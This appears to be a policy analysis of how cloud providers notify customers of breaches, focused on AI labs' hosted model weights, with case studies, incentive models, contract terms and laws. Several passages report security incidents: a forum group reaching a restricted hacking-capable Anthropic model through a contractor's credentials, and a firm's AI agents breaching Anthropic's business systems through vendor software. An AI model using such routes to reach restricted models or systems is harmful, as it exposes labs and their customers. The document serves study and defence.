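On 16 April the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued general advice about "potential unauthorized access to a legacy Oracle cloud environment", whose scope it said was still unconfirmed. It told organisations to reset the passwords of known affected users, monitor login records, and search scripts and configuration files for embedded passwords. Embedded passwords are hard to find and can keep working for years, which is a good reason not to dismiss a theft because the data is old.

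Oracle is also one of OpenAI's hosts, and in 2025 OpenAI reported that it had begun early training and inference (running finished models) at Oracle's Abilene campus. Nothing connects the stolen login details to those machines. But if a lab's host announces that a named product is safe, the lab needs to know whether that name covers the machines holding its weights and the login systems that protect them. A cluster built for a single lab may not belong to any named product.

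### Mixpanel and OpenAI

Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used OpenAI's website for developers. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company detected a "smishing" campaign (phishing by text message) on 8 November 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says Mixpanel became aware on 9 November that an attacker had got in and exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data.

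OpenAI waited 16 days to learn exactly what the attacker had taken. It hasn't said when Mixpanel first contacted it during that period, so outsiders can't tell how much of the wait came before that first notice and how much came after. Mixpanel hasn't explained the wait, though its review of login, session and export logs for all the affected accounts may have taken some time.

The data was not very sensitive. It covered names, email addresses, rough locations, browsers, operating systems and account numbers. OpenAI said the attacker got no passwords, access keys or conversations. It warned users about phishing emails and recommended turning on multi-factor authentication, but it didn't ask them to change their passwords or access keys.

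Mixpanel's public notice is much less informative. It describes the company's response in some detail but doesn't mention that anyone took data. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* dates the notice to a Thursday, the day after OpenAI published its own account, and notes that OpenAI provided more details. Anyone who wanted to know what the breach involved had to read the account from OpenAI, a Mixpanel customer.

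Mixpanel also wrote, "If you have not heard from us directly, you were not impacted." Okta gave its customers a similar assurance in October 2023 and was wrong. Mixpanel may well have been right, since it had checked its export logs, but customers can't safely rely on a supplier's silence. In August 2025 the software company Elastic read that intruders had attacked Salesloft's Drift, a sales tool it used. Although Elastic had received no notice that it was affected, it investigated and found that the breach had exposed one of its email accounts.

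OpenAI was in a better position than the US Commerce Department had been with Microsoft in 2023, because it had the stolen data and could examine it without relying on Mixpanel's summary. It then stopped using Mixpanel. A lab can drop an analytics tool quickly, but replacing a company that runs a large part of its computing would take far longer, so a lab's threat to leave such a company is weaker.

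### Anthropic's suppliers in 2026

In April 2026, members of an online forum got access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. They found the model using details from a data breach at another company, Mercor, which recruits people to help train AI.

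Anthropic said there was no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Both statements may be true if those models were also available through the contractor. The group reportedly used Mythos, and there is no suggestion that it copied the weights.

The details from Mercor were useful to the group because it also had a contractor's credentials, which Mercor could hardly have known. A supplier that judges stolen data harmless is guessing what else the thief has. LastPass made the same mistake with its encrypted storage key. A lab can guess better if the supplier lists what the thief took, even when none of it looks dangerous.

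In October, the security startup Cathedral tested Anthropic's business systems by setting AI agents to look for ways in, and the agents found some in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that they got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

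Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that these systems exposed some customers' contact and account details. But Anthropic said the agents never reached source code, customers' conversations or model weights.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its tests. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. They also disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules of Anthropic's programme that invites outsiders to test its systems.

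Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some of" Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. This is a good result for the monitoring, but it implies that some activity went unflagged, and a real thief would not have reported it. Nobody has named the software makers, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them noticed the agents or warned Anthropic.

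The October case also differs from the breaches at RSA and Okta. Cathedral used suppliers' software to get into Anthropic's systems, but the public accounts don't describe a break-in at the suppliers themselves, so the suppliers may have had nothing to report. A lab that relied entirely on suppliers' breach notices would miss this kind of intrusion even if every supplier was prompt and honest.

### OpenAI and Grafana Labs as better examples

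OpenAI told its users about the Mixpanel breach on 26 November 2025, one day after receiving the stolen data. It named the supplier, gave the dates and listed each kind of information involved. It could perhaps have warned users earlier that Mixpanel was investigating, but it didn't yet have the data and would have had little to tell them.

OpenAI corrected its notice once. It had written that the breach affected users of its developer service. On 19 December, 23 days after publication, it added a clarification at the top of the original post that a limited number of ChatGPT users were affected too. It said it had already contacted all of them, along with everyone else affected. Microsoft took 188 days to correct its crash-dump explanation.

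Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, was franker about its mistakes. In May 2026 attackers got into the company through TanStack, a collection of programming tools they had tampered with. Grafana detected malicious activity on 11 May and quickly replaced many of the access tokens that might have been exposed, but missed one, which the attackers used to enter its code repositories. Grafana disclosed this and admitted that it had at first wrongly concluded that one of its automated processes was unaffected. LastPass left this kind of detail out of its first notices in 2022.

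Both companies had advantages that the notorious five mostly lacked. OpenAI could point to a supplier's failure, had the exact data, and was announcing a fairly mild loss. Grafana had detected the activity itself, and the attack had begun with someone else's software. It also had little chance of keeping the theft quiet, because on 16 May the attackers demanded a ransom and threatened to publish its code. Once Grafana refused to pay, giving a full account was clearly better than leaving the attackers to describe the theft.

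Honesty probably mattered too, since many companies in a similar position have disclosed less. Mixpanel, for example, detected the attack on its systems and reviewed its logs, but published almost nothing about what the attacker took.

A cloud provider that lost a lab's weights would have few of these advantages. The loss would be severe, and the provider might be at fault. It might not have logs good enough to show what the thief copied. A government that wanted the weights for its own use would have no reason to demand a ransom or announce the theft, so the provider would be under much less pressure to disclose the theft first.

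## Why do providers say little at first, and when is that justified?

A provider that has just found an intruder usually has both good and selfish reasons to say little. The good reasons protect customers, but each justifies withholding only certain facts for a limited time. The selfish reasons, such as worries about lawsuits, lost business and the share price, can last for years.

### Reasons that protect customers

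| Reason to hold back | When it holds | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is incomplete | The provider would be guessing at the cause or the number of victims | It knows enough to recommend a useful precaution |
| A warning could alert the intruder | The intruder is still inside and thinks nobody has noticed | The intruder is out or has noticed, or the continuing theft is worse than a clumsy removal |
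| A flaw has no fix yet | Other attackers could find the flaw from the notice | A fix is ready, or attackers are already using the flaw widely |
| Police or a security agency ask for silence | The request is specific and has an end date | The date passes or the agency withdraws the request |
| A false alarm would be costly | The precaution is expensive and a theft is unlikely | A theft becomes likely enough to justify the cost, or a cheaper precaution turns up |

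Security agencies from five countries warn that a hasty response can alert intruders, who may then hide their tracks or do more damage, for example by setting off ransomware (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, 2020). They list early password resets among the common mistakes, because an intruder who holds several logins will switch to another.

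CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) advises the same caution, but also requires defenders to weigh the risk of leaving the intruder inside while they investigate. CISA counts containment as successful when no new signs of compromise appear, a test that depends on good monitoring. LastPass, for example, had noticed no new signs by mid-September 2022, when an attacker was still copying its backups.

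Secrecy is also less useful once a thief has copied something valuable. LastPass could not undo the theft of the vaults by removing the intruder from its systems, so customers needed a warning whether or not the intruder was still there.

A provider can sometimes warn customers without alerting the intruder. CISA advises agencies to phone the users of compromised machines rather than email them, presumably because the intruder may be reading the email. A provider with a few very large customers could phone them all in an afternoon, but one with 18,000 customers could hardly keep such a warning quiet.

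### F5's 67 days

F5 makes equipment that directs and protects companies' network traffic. On 9 August 2025 it discovered that hackers working for a government had broken in. According to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*, the hackers had taken some source code for BIG-IP, its main product line, and details of flaws that F5 was still fixing. In September the US Justice Department allowed F5 to delay its public disclosure under an exception for cases that threaten national security or public safety.

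F5 announced the breach and released fixes on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reported that the intruders had "long-term, persistent access". Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 Security Incident* notes that scans had found more than 260,000 F5 systems exposed to the internet, and that the October update listed 44 flaws. Customers then had to install the fixes quickly, and federal agencies had a week to update the core products.

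This delay is easier to defend than most. If F5 had described the flaws in August, other attackers would have learned of them before customers could install a fix. Secrecy didn't protect customers from the thieves, who already had the details, but F5 said it had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws.

F5 could still have firmly reminded customers in August to keep BIG-IP's administration pages off the public internet. It already gave this advice, so repeating it would have revealed no flaw. In F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), its security chief answers the question "Why didn't you disclose the incident sooner?" by saying that the company wanted to be timely, accurate and "actionable", and was working with the authorities. That doesn't explain why customers heard nothing in the three weeks or more before the Justice Department gave permission to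 delay disclosure. The unfinished fixes may be the reason, but F5 didn't say so.

### Share prices

Managers may fear how investors will react to a breach, but most studies find that share prices fall only slightly. *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (2024), which reviews this research, cites one study that found an average fall of 0.37% around data breaches and another that found a loss of 3.5% over a year after allowing for other influences. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, found that the market reacted only briefly to a company's first disclosed hack, although the hack affected company policy for up to five years.

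These averages have a serious weakness because companies chose to disclose most of the attacks in such studies. Business-school researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne tried to correct for this by studying attacks on listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They compared attacks that the companies disclosed with attacks that the companies hid and outsiders later exposed. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives their results.

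| Who revealed the attack | Average fall in three days | Average fall in a month |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Outsiders | 1.5% | 3.56% |

For a company worth $50 billion, the monthly falls come to $360 million and $1.78 billion. The researchers conclude that companies hide their worst attacks. They reached the same conclusion when they measured severity in other ways, including an index based on the type and number of records stolen. Those other measures matter because investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself, which would make the hidden attacks look worse than they were.

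They also estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors see about a 40% chance that one has happened. That figure is rough because the researchers could only study hidden attacks that eventually came to light.

*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 filings by 36 companies under a 2023 US rule that requires listed companies to report cyber incidents that matter to investors. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07% between the close on the day before a filing and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49% on average, while shares in larger companies rose 0.43%.

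The gap between large and small companies may be exaggerated. Block sorted companies by their value at the time of the study, so a company whose shares had collapsed since its breach would count as small. Block also didn't subtract movements in the wider market. Still, the result suggests that a company the size of Microsoft or Oracle has little to fear from investors in the week after a notice, so concern about share prices probably doesn't explain much of why the largest providers say little.

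Some managers can also profit personally from delay by trading on the news before it is public. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld news of an attack. Managers were less likely to trade on the news where state law clearly required them to report the attack.

### Lawsuits and lost customers

Lawsuits are probably a stronger motive. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* describes a sharp rise in data breach lawsuits since 2020, which the law firm thinks may be due to a California privacy law. The law lets people claim $100 to $750 each when a breach exposes their data, so a breach affecting a million Californians could lead to claims of up to $750 million.

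Researchers disagree about how likely a lawsuit is after a breach. Amir, Levi and Livne write that lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically, which they think is probably the real reason companies keep quiet. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, cite studies showing that the vast majority of cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. Both could be right, because listed companies that announce a breach are a small and unusually visible share of all victims.

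The threat of a lawsuit can also encourage disclosure, since a company may face a worse lawsuit if it is caught hiding a breach. In the 2010–2015 data, companies that disclosed attacks were more often in high-tech industries, where lawsuits are more common.

There is less evidence about lost customers. Thousands of British customers left LastPass after its November 2022 notice, but few gave the breach as their reason. Companies that depend on a provider for logins or computing can't leave as easily as a person can switch password managers.

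### What lawyers keep off paper

Outside lawyers often run breach investigations. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. One reason is attorney-client privilege, which generally protects a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer from disclosure in court. American law also protects many documents written in preparation for a lawsuit. If the lawyers hire the forensic investigators, the company can argue that these protections cover the investigators' findings too.

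To find out how this affects investigations, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always asked for a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer explained that when the other side demands a report, "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one.'" Many of the lawyers said that two American court cases had made them less confident of keeping such reports secret.

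When investigators do write a report, lawyers help shape it. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several lawyers said they were unlikely to want a report if the company's security had been very poor, so the worst failures may be the least documented. Law firms also give this advice openly. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes one that suggests considering no investigative report at all.

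This affects business customers directly. Schwarcz and colleagues found that a breached company's business partners commonly receive short oral updates with only basic facts. Oracle's customers described something similar in 2025, though nobody has shown that lawyers were the reason. If investigators never write a full account, the provider may have nothing to send customers months later, when the investigation is over and the reasons for caution no longer apply.

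The lawyers argue in their defence that early theories are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive blamed a breach on the IT director's hacked computer, but timestamps showed that the breach had begun before the computer was hacked. The lawyers' point is fair, and Microsoft's crash-dump explanation shows what can happen when a company publishes a theory too soon. But investigators can still write down the evidence and label a theory as a theory. Some investigators complained that passing every request through lawyers slowed the work, and that evidence could disappear in the meantime.

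The researchers acknowledge that interviews are better at showing how a practice works than how common it is. They found many of the lawyers through insurers' lists of approved firms and did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. The lawyers who relied on insurers for work were the most opposed to written reports, while those at larger and more expensive firms decided case by case. A large cloud provider would probably hire one of these larger firms. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) added data on commercial relationships and a workshop to check the findings. But it also relied on 69 interviews, apparently the same ones, so it is not independent confirmation.

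### A calculation that leaves out the customer

A simple model shows how these interests can lead to silence. Suppose that disclosing a breach now would cost a provider $30 million in lawsuits, lost business and staff time. If it says nothing and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If somebody does find out, it pays the $30 million plus another $70 million for having hidden the breach. Let *D* be the cost of disclosing, *A* the added penalty and *q* the chance of being found out. A provider that considers only its own costs stays silent when

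*q* × (*D* + *A*) < *D*.

Equivalently, the provider stays silent when the expected penalty, *q* × *A*, is smaller than the expected saving, (1 − *q*) × *D*. With a 10% chance of being found out, silence costs the provider $10 million on average and disclosure costs it $30 million. If silence also causes customers to lose $150 million because they don't replace their keys in time, it is much the worse choice overall, but the provider doesn't count that loss.

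The table shows how better detection by customers, or a fine for late notice, would change the result. Disclosure costs $30 million in every row.

| Change | Chance of being found out | Cost if found out | Average cost of silence | Cheaper for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $100m | $10m | Silence |
| A $150m fine | 10% | $250m | $25m | Silence |
| Better detection by customers | 25% | $100m | $25m | Silence |
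| The fine and better detection | 25% | $250m | $62.5m | Disclosure |
| Much better detection | 50% | $100m | $50m | Disclosure |

Neither the fine nor the modest improvement in detection is enough alone to make the provider disclose, but together they are. Replacing the fine with a duty to repay customers' entire $150 million loss would not change the result, because nine times out of ten the provider would never have to pay it. With no other change, the provider would also disclose if doing so cost less than about $7.8 million, perhaps because its contracts limited its liability for breaches it reported promptly.

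Fines are a poor way to make providers disclose thefts that are very hard to detect. If a government copied model weights for its own use and the chance of discovery were 1%, the fine would have to exceed $2.9 billion before disclosure became cheaper for the provider than silence.

The model fits some of the evidence. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies that hid attacks had fewer stock analysts following them, and so less chance of being caught. Grafana Labs disclosed its breach fully when the attackers were already threatening to publish its code. By the same reasoning, a provider can announce a break-in but not mention that keys were stolen if nobody else is likely to find out.

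But in the model, silence is permanent, while a real provider may wait a week because it expects to learn something useful. The model also leaves out that some managers care about their customers. For example, RSA's chairman insisted on an announcement even after a colleague pointed out that no law required one.

### Are early notices bound to be wrong?

Providers can also argue that anything they publish early will turn out to be wrong. Early explanations of the cause often do, but a first notice doesn't need to include one.

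*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, examined how American companies responded when the 2023 rule made them report faster. They disclosed breaches much sooner after discovering them, but their first filings were shorter, less specific and more likely to have follow-ups. Faster reporting was therefore somewhat less detailed, though a vague filing can still be accurate. Investors reacted more strongly to these filings than to other breach announcements, so they probably learned something from them.

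An honest early notice could contain:

- what the provider has confirmed, with dates
- what it doesn't know, especially whether the intruder copied keys, tokens or passwords
- the largest loss that the evidence allows, and how the provider worked it out
- precautions to take now, starting with the cheapest
- which records investigators have searched, and how far back those records go
- the date of the next update, even if there may be nothing new to report

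The largest possible loss is often easier to establish than the actual loss, because it depends on what the intruder could reach rather than what the intruder did. Okta's 2022 figure of 366 customers was an estimate of this kind. In October 2023, Okta knew that an intruder had controlled an account with access to support cases. It could have told every customer who used the support system to assume that the intruder had their contact details and any files they had uploaded, and it would not have needed to correct that notice in November.

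An upper limit can be wrong if the intruder has a second account that nobody has found, and it can be too broad to help. Microsoft's stolen key could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, so a warning to every customer would not have identified who was in danger. Customers also couldn't cancel the key themselves. In a case like that, it makes sense for the provider to spend a few days narrowing the list of affected customers.

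In August 2022, LastPass knew enough to write a much better notice, such as: "The stolen code included an encrypted key to our backups. We do not know whether the thief can decrypt it, and we have now replaced it. If your master password is weak, change your email and banking passwords today." Later findings would not have contradicted any of this. LastPass would have had to replace the key first, to avoid telling the thief what to look for. Replacing it by 25 August would probably have ended the copying four weeks earlier.

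### When customers stop listening

Customers may ignore a provider that keeps warning them of the worst. Whether they should depends on the cost of the precaution and how often the warnings are real. Suppose a precaution takes $20,000 of staff time and prevents a loss of $1 million if the breach is real. It is worth taking whenever the chance of a real breach is above 2%. If one warning in ten is real, a customer who acts on all ten spends $200,000 to save $1 million. If only one in a hundred is real, the customer spends $2 million to save the same amount and would do better to ignore the warnings.

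Quite a few false alarms are therefore acceptable if providers ask customers for something that takes little work. Ending login sessions takes minutes, so weak evidence justifies asking for it. Asking customers to replace thousands of tokens or rebuild a network requires stronger evidence. But customers don't weigh every email this carefully, and some thought Microsoft's genuine notices were spam. A provider that uses the same urgent wording for every incident will make customers more likely to dismiss genuine notices.

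It also helps to tell customers when a warning proves unnecessary, as Okta did when it cut its list of potentially affected customers from 366 to two. Customers can then see how often the provider's warnings are right and decide how quickly to act on the next one.

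## What must a cloud provider tell a lab about compromised weights?

Microsoft and Google promise in their standard terms to tell a customer "without undue delay" once they know that an intruder has accessed its data. AWS makes a similar promise, but only for personal data, which doesn't ordinarily include model weights. Laws with fixed deadlines mostly require reports to governments or investors, not to customers. Some new AI laws require a report of stolen weights only if someone has been hurt.

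### The standard contracts

In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure "Your Content". That term covers the software and data a customer transfers to AWS and any computational results the customer derives from them there. Weights therefore count as the lab's content whether the lab uploads them or trains them on Amazon's chips. But no clause in the agreement requires AWS to tell a customer about a breach.

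That clause is in a separate data processing addendum. AWS's service terms apply the addendum only to customers who process "Customer Data" as the addendum defines it (AWS, 2026). In *New Global Amazon Web Services Data Processing Addendum* (Woolf), AWS says the addendum covers customers anywhere who use its services to process personal data. The version for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of services run from within the EU, defines customer data as personal data that the customer uploads (AWS, 2025). If a thief copied only weights, the clause would not oblige AWS to tell the lab.

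AWS might well tell a customer as large as Anthropic anyway. A lab's account may also hold users' names and conversations, so a wide break-in could trigger the clause. But AWS could then meet its duty by reporting the breach of personal data without mentioning the weights.

Microsoft and Google make broader promises. Microsoft (2025) defines customer data as "all data", including software, that a customer provides by using the service. This clearly covers uploaded weights and probably covers weights trained on Microsoft's machines, although Microsoft, unlike AWS, doesn't mention computational results. The notice clause in Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* covers all customer data, not only personal data.

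| | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the notice clause cover weights? | No, only personal data | Yes, at least if uploaded | Probably |
| What is an incident? | A breach of AWS's security that exposes, alters or destroys this data | The same, while Microsoft is processing the data | The same, on systems Google controls |
| When does the duty start? | When AWS becomes aware | When Microsoft becomes aware | When Google becomes aware |
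| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | "Promptly and without undue delay" | "Promptly and without undue delay" |
| Required content | What AWS is able to disclose | "Detailed information" | What happened, resources affected, Google's response, advice and a contact |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees for the services involved | 12 months' fees for the service | In the main service contract |

The AWS notice terms in the table come from the European addendum, and the Microsoft terms come from the April 2025 edition. Microsoft now offers a November 2026 edition, but a customer keeps the edition that was current when its subscription began or was last renewed, so the older terms may still apply to some customers.

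Google's promise about what a breach notice will contain is the most useful of the three, because a lab could use it to insist on knowing which of its resources the intruder reached. The contract also requires staged disclosure, so if Google doesn't have all the facts at first, it must send what it has and follow up without undue delay. None of the three clauses specifically requires the provider to say which logs it searched or how far back those logs went.

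In January 2023, Oracle extended its breach-notification clause to cover "Your Content" (Oracle, 2023), a term it defines in its service contracts and that probably includes weights. But the newer version of its data processing agreement opens by applying the agreement to personal information that Oracle handles for the customer (Oracle, 2025), which leaves some room for argument about whether Oracle must report a theft of weights alone. Oracle expects more of its own suppliers, requiring those that control personal data to report any security incident involving their services within 24 hours.

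### What has to happen before the provider owes a notice

The event that triggers the duty to notify may matter more than the requirement to do so "without undue delay". AWS, Microsoft and Google must notify a customer once they become aware of a breach that led to one of the listed harms to the customer's data, such as unauthorised access. Suppose a provider finds an intruder in its administrative systems but can't tell whether the intruder opened a lab's storage. It could argue that it isn't yet aware of any unauthorised access to the lab's data. If its logs are too poor to show whether this happened, it might never have to notify the lab.

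The clauses also don't define awareness. In 2023, for example, Okta could have dated its awareness from its own finding rather than from 1Password's warning.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, has a firmer deadline. *GDPR Breach Notification*, Microsoft's guide to its duties under European privacy law, says the company notifies customers within 72 hours. But the 72 hours run from when Microsoft "declared a breach", so the company controls the starting date. It also makes an exception if it believes a notice would increase the risk to other customers. A flaw affecting many customers might justify a short delay, but the guide doesn't limit how long the exception can last.

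Under another exception in the guide, Microsoft doesn't notify customers about personal data that it has confirmed nobody can read, such as encrypted files whose keys are safe. This is sensible if the keys are safe, but LastPass wrongly assumed that its storage key was safe.

Microsoft's 2025 addendum requires customers to report any "possible misuse" of their accounts promptly, but Microsoft's own duty to report begins only with an actual breach. Microsoft therefore wouldn't have to tell a lab about odd activity in its own systems, even though the lab would have to report similar activity on its Azure account.

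The provider's duty is also limited to breaches of its own security. If an intruder steals a lab employee's login and uses it to copy weights, the provider's systems may have worked as designed. Microsoft's guide says it doesn't monitor or respond to incidents that fall within the customer's responsibility. AWS's customer agreement makes customers responsible for activity under their accounts, authorised or not, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. This division is fair when the lab has lost a password, but early in an investigation the lab and the provider may not yet know whose security failed.

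A notice could also fail to reach the lab. Microsoft may deliver it by any means it chooses, and customers must keep their contact details up to date. AWS's customer agreement lets it give notice by email or by posting on its website, and treats an email as received even if the customer never gets it. A lab would also have to be careful about passing on what it learned, because the AWS agreement forbids customers to disclose AWS's confidential information, which could include non-public details of a break-in.

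### What the provider would owe in damages

The liability terms give a provider little financial reason to disclose a breach quickly. The AWS agreement excludes liability for "the value of your content" and for lost profits, and caps other liability at 12 months' fees for the services involved.

Suppose a lab paid AWS $4 billion last year for the services involved, and values its stolen model at $30 billion. AWS's liability would be capped at $4 billion, but the lab couldn't claim any of that for the model, because the agreement excludes the model's value. The lab might recover some direct costs, such as the cost of an investigation. For customers in the EU, AWS lifts the exclusions and the cap in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which might include deliberately hiding a theft.

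An online subscription agreement that Microsoft last updated in 2019 has a similar cap and excludes lost profits and "loss of business information". It makes an exception when one side violates the other's intellectual property rights. A lab might try to use this exception, but Microsoft would reply that the thief, not Microsoft, had violated the lab's rights.

These limits are the same whether a provider reports a theft within a day or waits a month, so they don't reward prompt reporting.

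### The contracts nobody can read

Frontier labs spend billions of dollars on computing, so they almost certainly negotiate their own contracts instead of accepting standard terms. These contracts are mostly secret, and outsiders can't check whether a lab has secured a 24-hour deadline for breach notice, a much higher liability cap or a clause that mentions weights.

The standard terms are still a useful guide to where negotiations start. Microsoft says its addendum applies to every customer with an existing agreement and overrides conflicting terms, so it may act as a minimum even for a large customer. A lab negotiating with AWS would need to add a duty missing from the standard terms.

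Newer hosts are harder to judge. CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, said in its 2025 prospectus that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from customers who had committed to buy computing in advance, typically for years. So its standard terms probably reveal even less about what it has promised a lab.

### Laws that reach the provider

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law that most directly requires a cloud provider to tell its customer about a breach. A provider that processes personal data for a customer must report a breach of that data to the customer without undue delay. The customer then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the customer's deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the regulator only for high-risk breaches.

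Weights aren't usually treated as personal data, because the numbers don't identify anyone by themselves. But models can sometimes reproduce names and other details from their training data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators have to consider how easily someone could extract people's data from it. A lab could use this opinion to argue that a provider must report stolen weights, but it would have to concede that its model contains personal data, which most labs would rather not do.

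**NIS2**, an EU cybersecurity directive, covers cloud and data-centre companies directly, whether or not a breach involves personal data. A provider must send the national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

EU rules from 2024 define a significant incident for cloud providers. One test is whether a suspected malicious act has compromised the confidentiality of data stored or processed in the service. A theft of hosted weights should meet it. (Another test concerns stolen trade secrets, but only the provider's own.)

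The directive's duty to customers is weaker. A provider must notify them "where appropriate" of significant incidents likely to harm the service they receive. Copying weights doesn't interrupt a service, so a provider might conclude that this duty doesn't apply. The provider must also tell customers who may be affected by a significant threat how they can respond. That is a better basis for warning the lab, but neither duty has a fixed deadline. It is also less clear how far NIS2 would help a lab whose weights were stolen from a data centre in Texas.

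Since December 2023, US securities law has required listed American companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. They must decide without unreasonable delay. The rule covers Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Oracle and CoreWeave. But each would consider whether a theft of weights mattered to its own investors, and one customer's loss might not be material to a company of Microsoft's size.

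The rule also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own. A listed lab would therefore have to consider a theft from its host's machines, and Anthropic would come under the rule once it listed its shares. In both cases the filing is for investors. It doesn't have to include technical details that would help a thief, and it might not give the lab enough to act on.

**US critical-infrastructure rules.** CIRCIA, a 2022 law, will require companies in critical industries to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The requirement won't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline and then aimed for May 2026. The draft covers break-ins through a compromised cloud provider, but it would require a report only to the government, not to the provider's customers.

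### Laws that reach only the lab

California, New York and the EU have also written incident rules for AI developers, which apply to the company that develops a model, not the one that hosts it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also developers, but only of their own models.

| Rule | Does theft of weights alone count? | Deadline runs from | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
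| California's SB 53 | No | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, as amended | The developer's conclusion that an incident occurred | 72 hours | A state AI office |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Awareness that the model is involved | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. This makes it a poor early-warning rule. A foreign government could steal a model and use it for months of espionage without physically hurting anyone. Even if somebody died, investigators might never connect the death to the stolen copy.

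The law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and it bars misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. A lab that overstated its hosts' security could be fined even if it had no duty to report the theft.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher. It made theft of weights a reportable incident if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been injured. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that largely replaced its text with California's definitions but kept the shorter 72-hour deadline. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

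The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of the three that clearly covers theft on its own. It came out in July 2025 and is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to send an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their most capable models, and updates while the incident remains open. The code gives weight exfiltration as an example of such a breach.

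A company that hasn't signed still has to report serious incidents under the AI Act. But the Act defines these by their consequences, such as deaths or damage to critical infrastructure, so the theft of weights might not qualify.

No general US federal law requires a lab to report stolen weights, or a host to tell the lab about them. Several frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026, and one of them could change this, but none had become law.

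### If the provider takes 20 days

Suppose a listed lab has signed the EU code and keeps a copy of its newest model in a provider's data centre in Ireland. On Tuesday 2 March 2027 the provider concludes that an intruder has copied the weights, but it doesn't tell the lab until 22 March.

| Date (2027) | What happens or falls due | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The contract duty and the NIS2 deadlines begin | Provider |
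| 3 March | NIS2 early warning to the authority | Provider |
| 5 March | Fuller NIS2 notification; end of a 72-hour contract deadline, if there is one | Provider |
| 22 March | The provider tells the lab, and the lab's duties begin | Provider |
| 25 March | GDPR report, if the intruder also took personal data; New York report, if someone has been hurt | Lab |
| 27 March | Initial report under the EU code | Lab |
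| 30 March | Securities filing, if the lab decided on 24 March that the theft was material | Lab |
| 5 April | NIS2 final report | Provider |
| 6 April | California report, if someone has been hurt | Lab |

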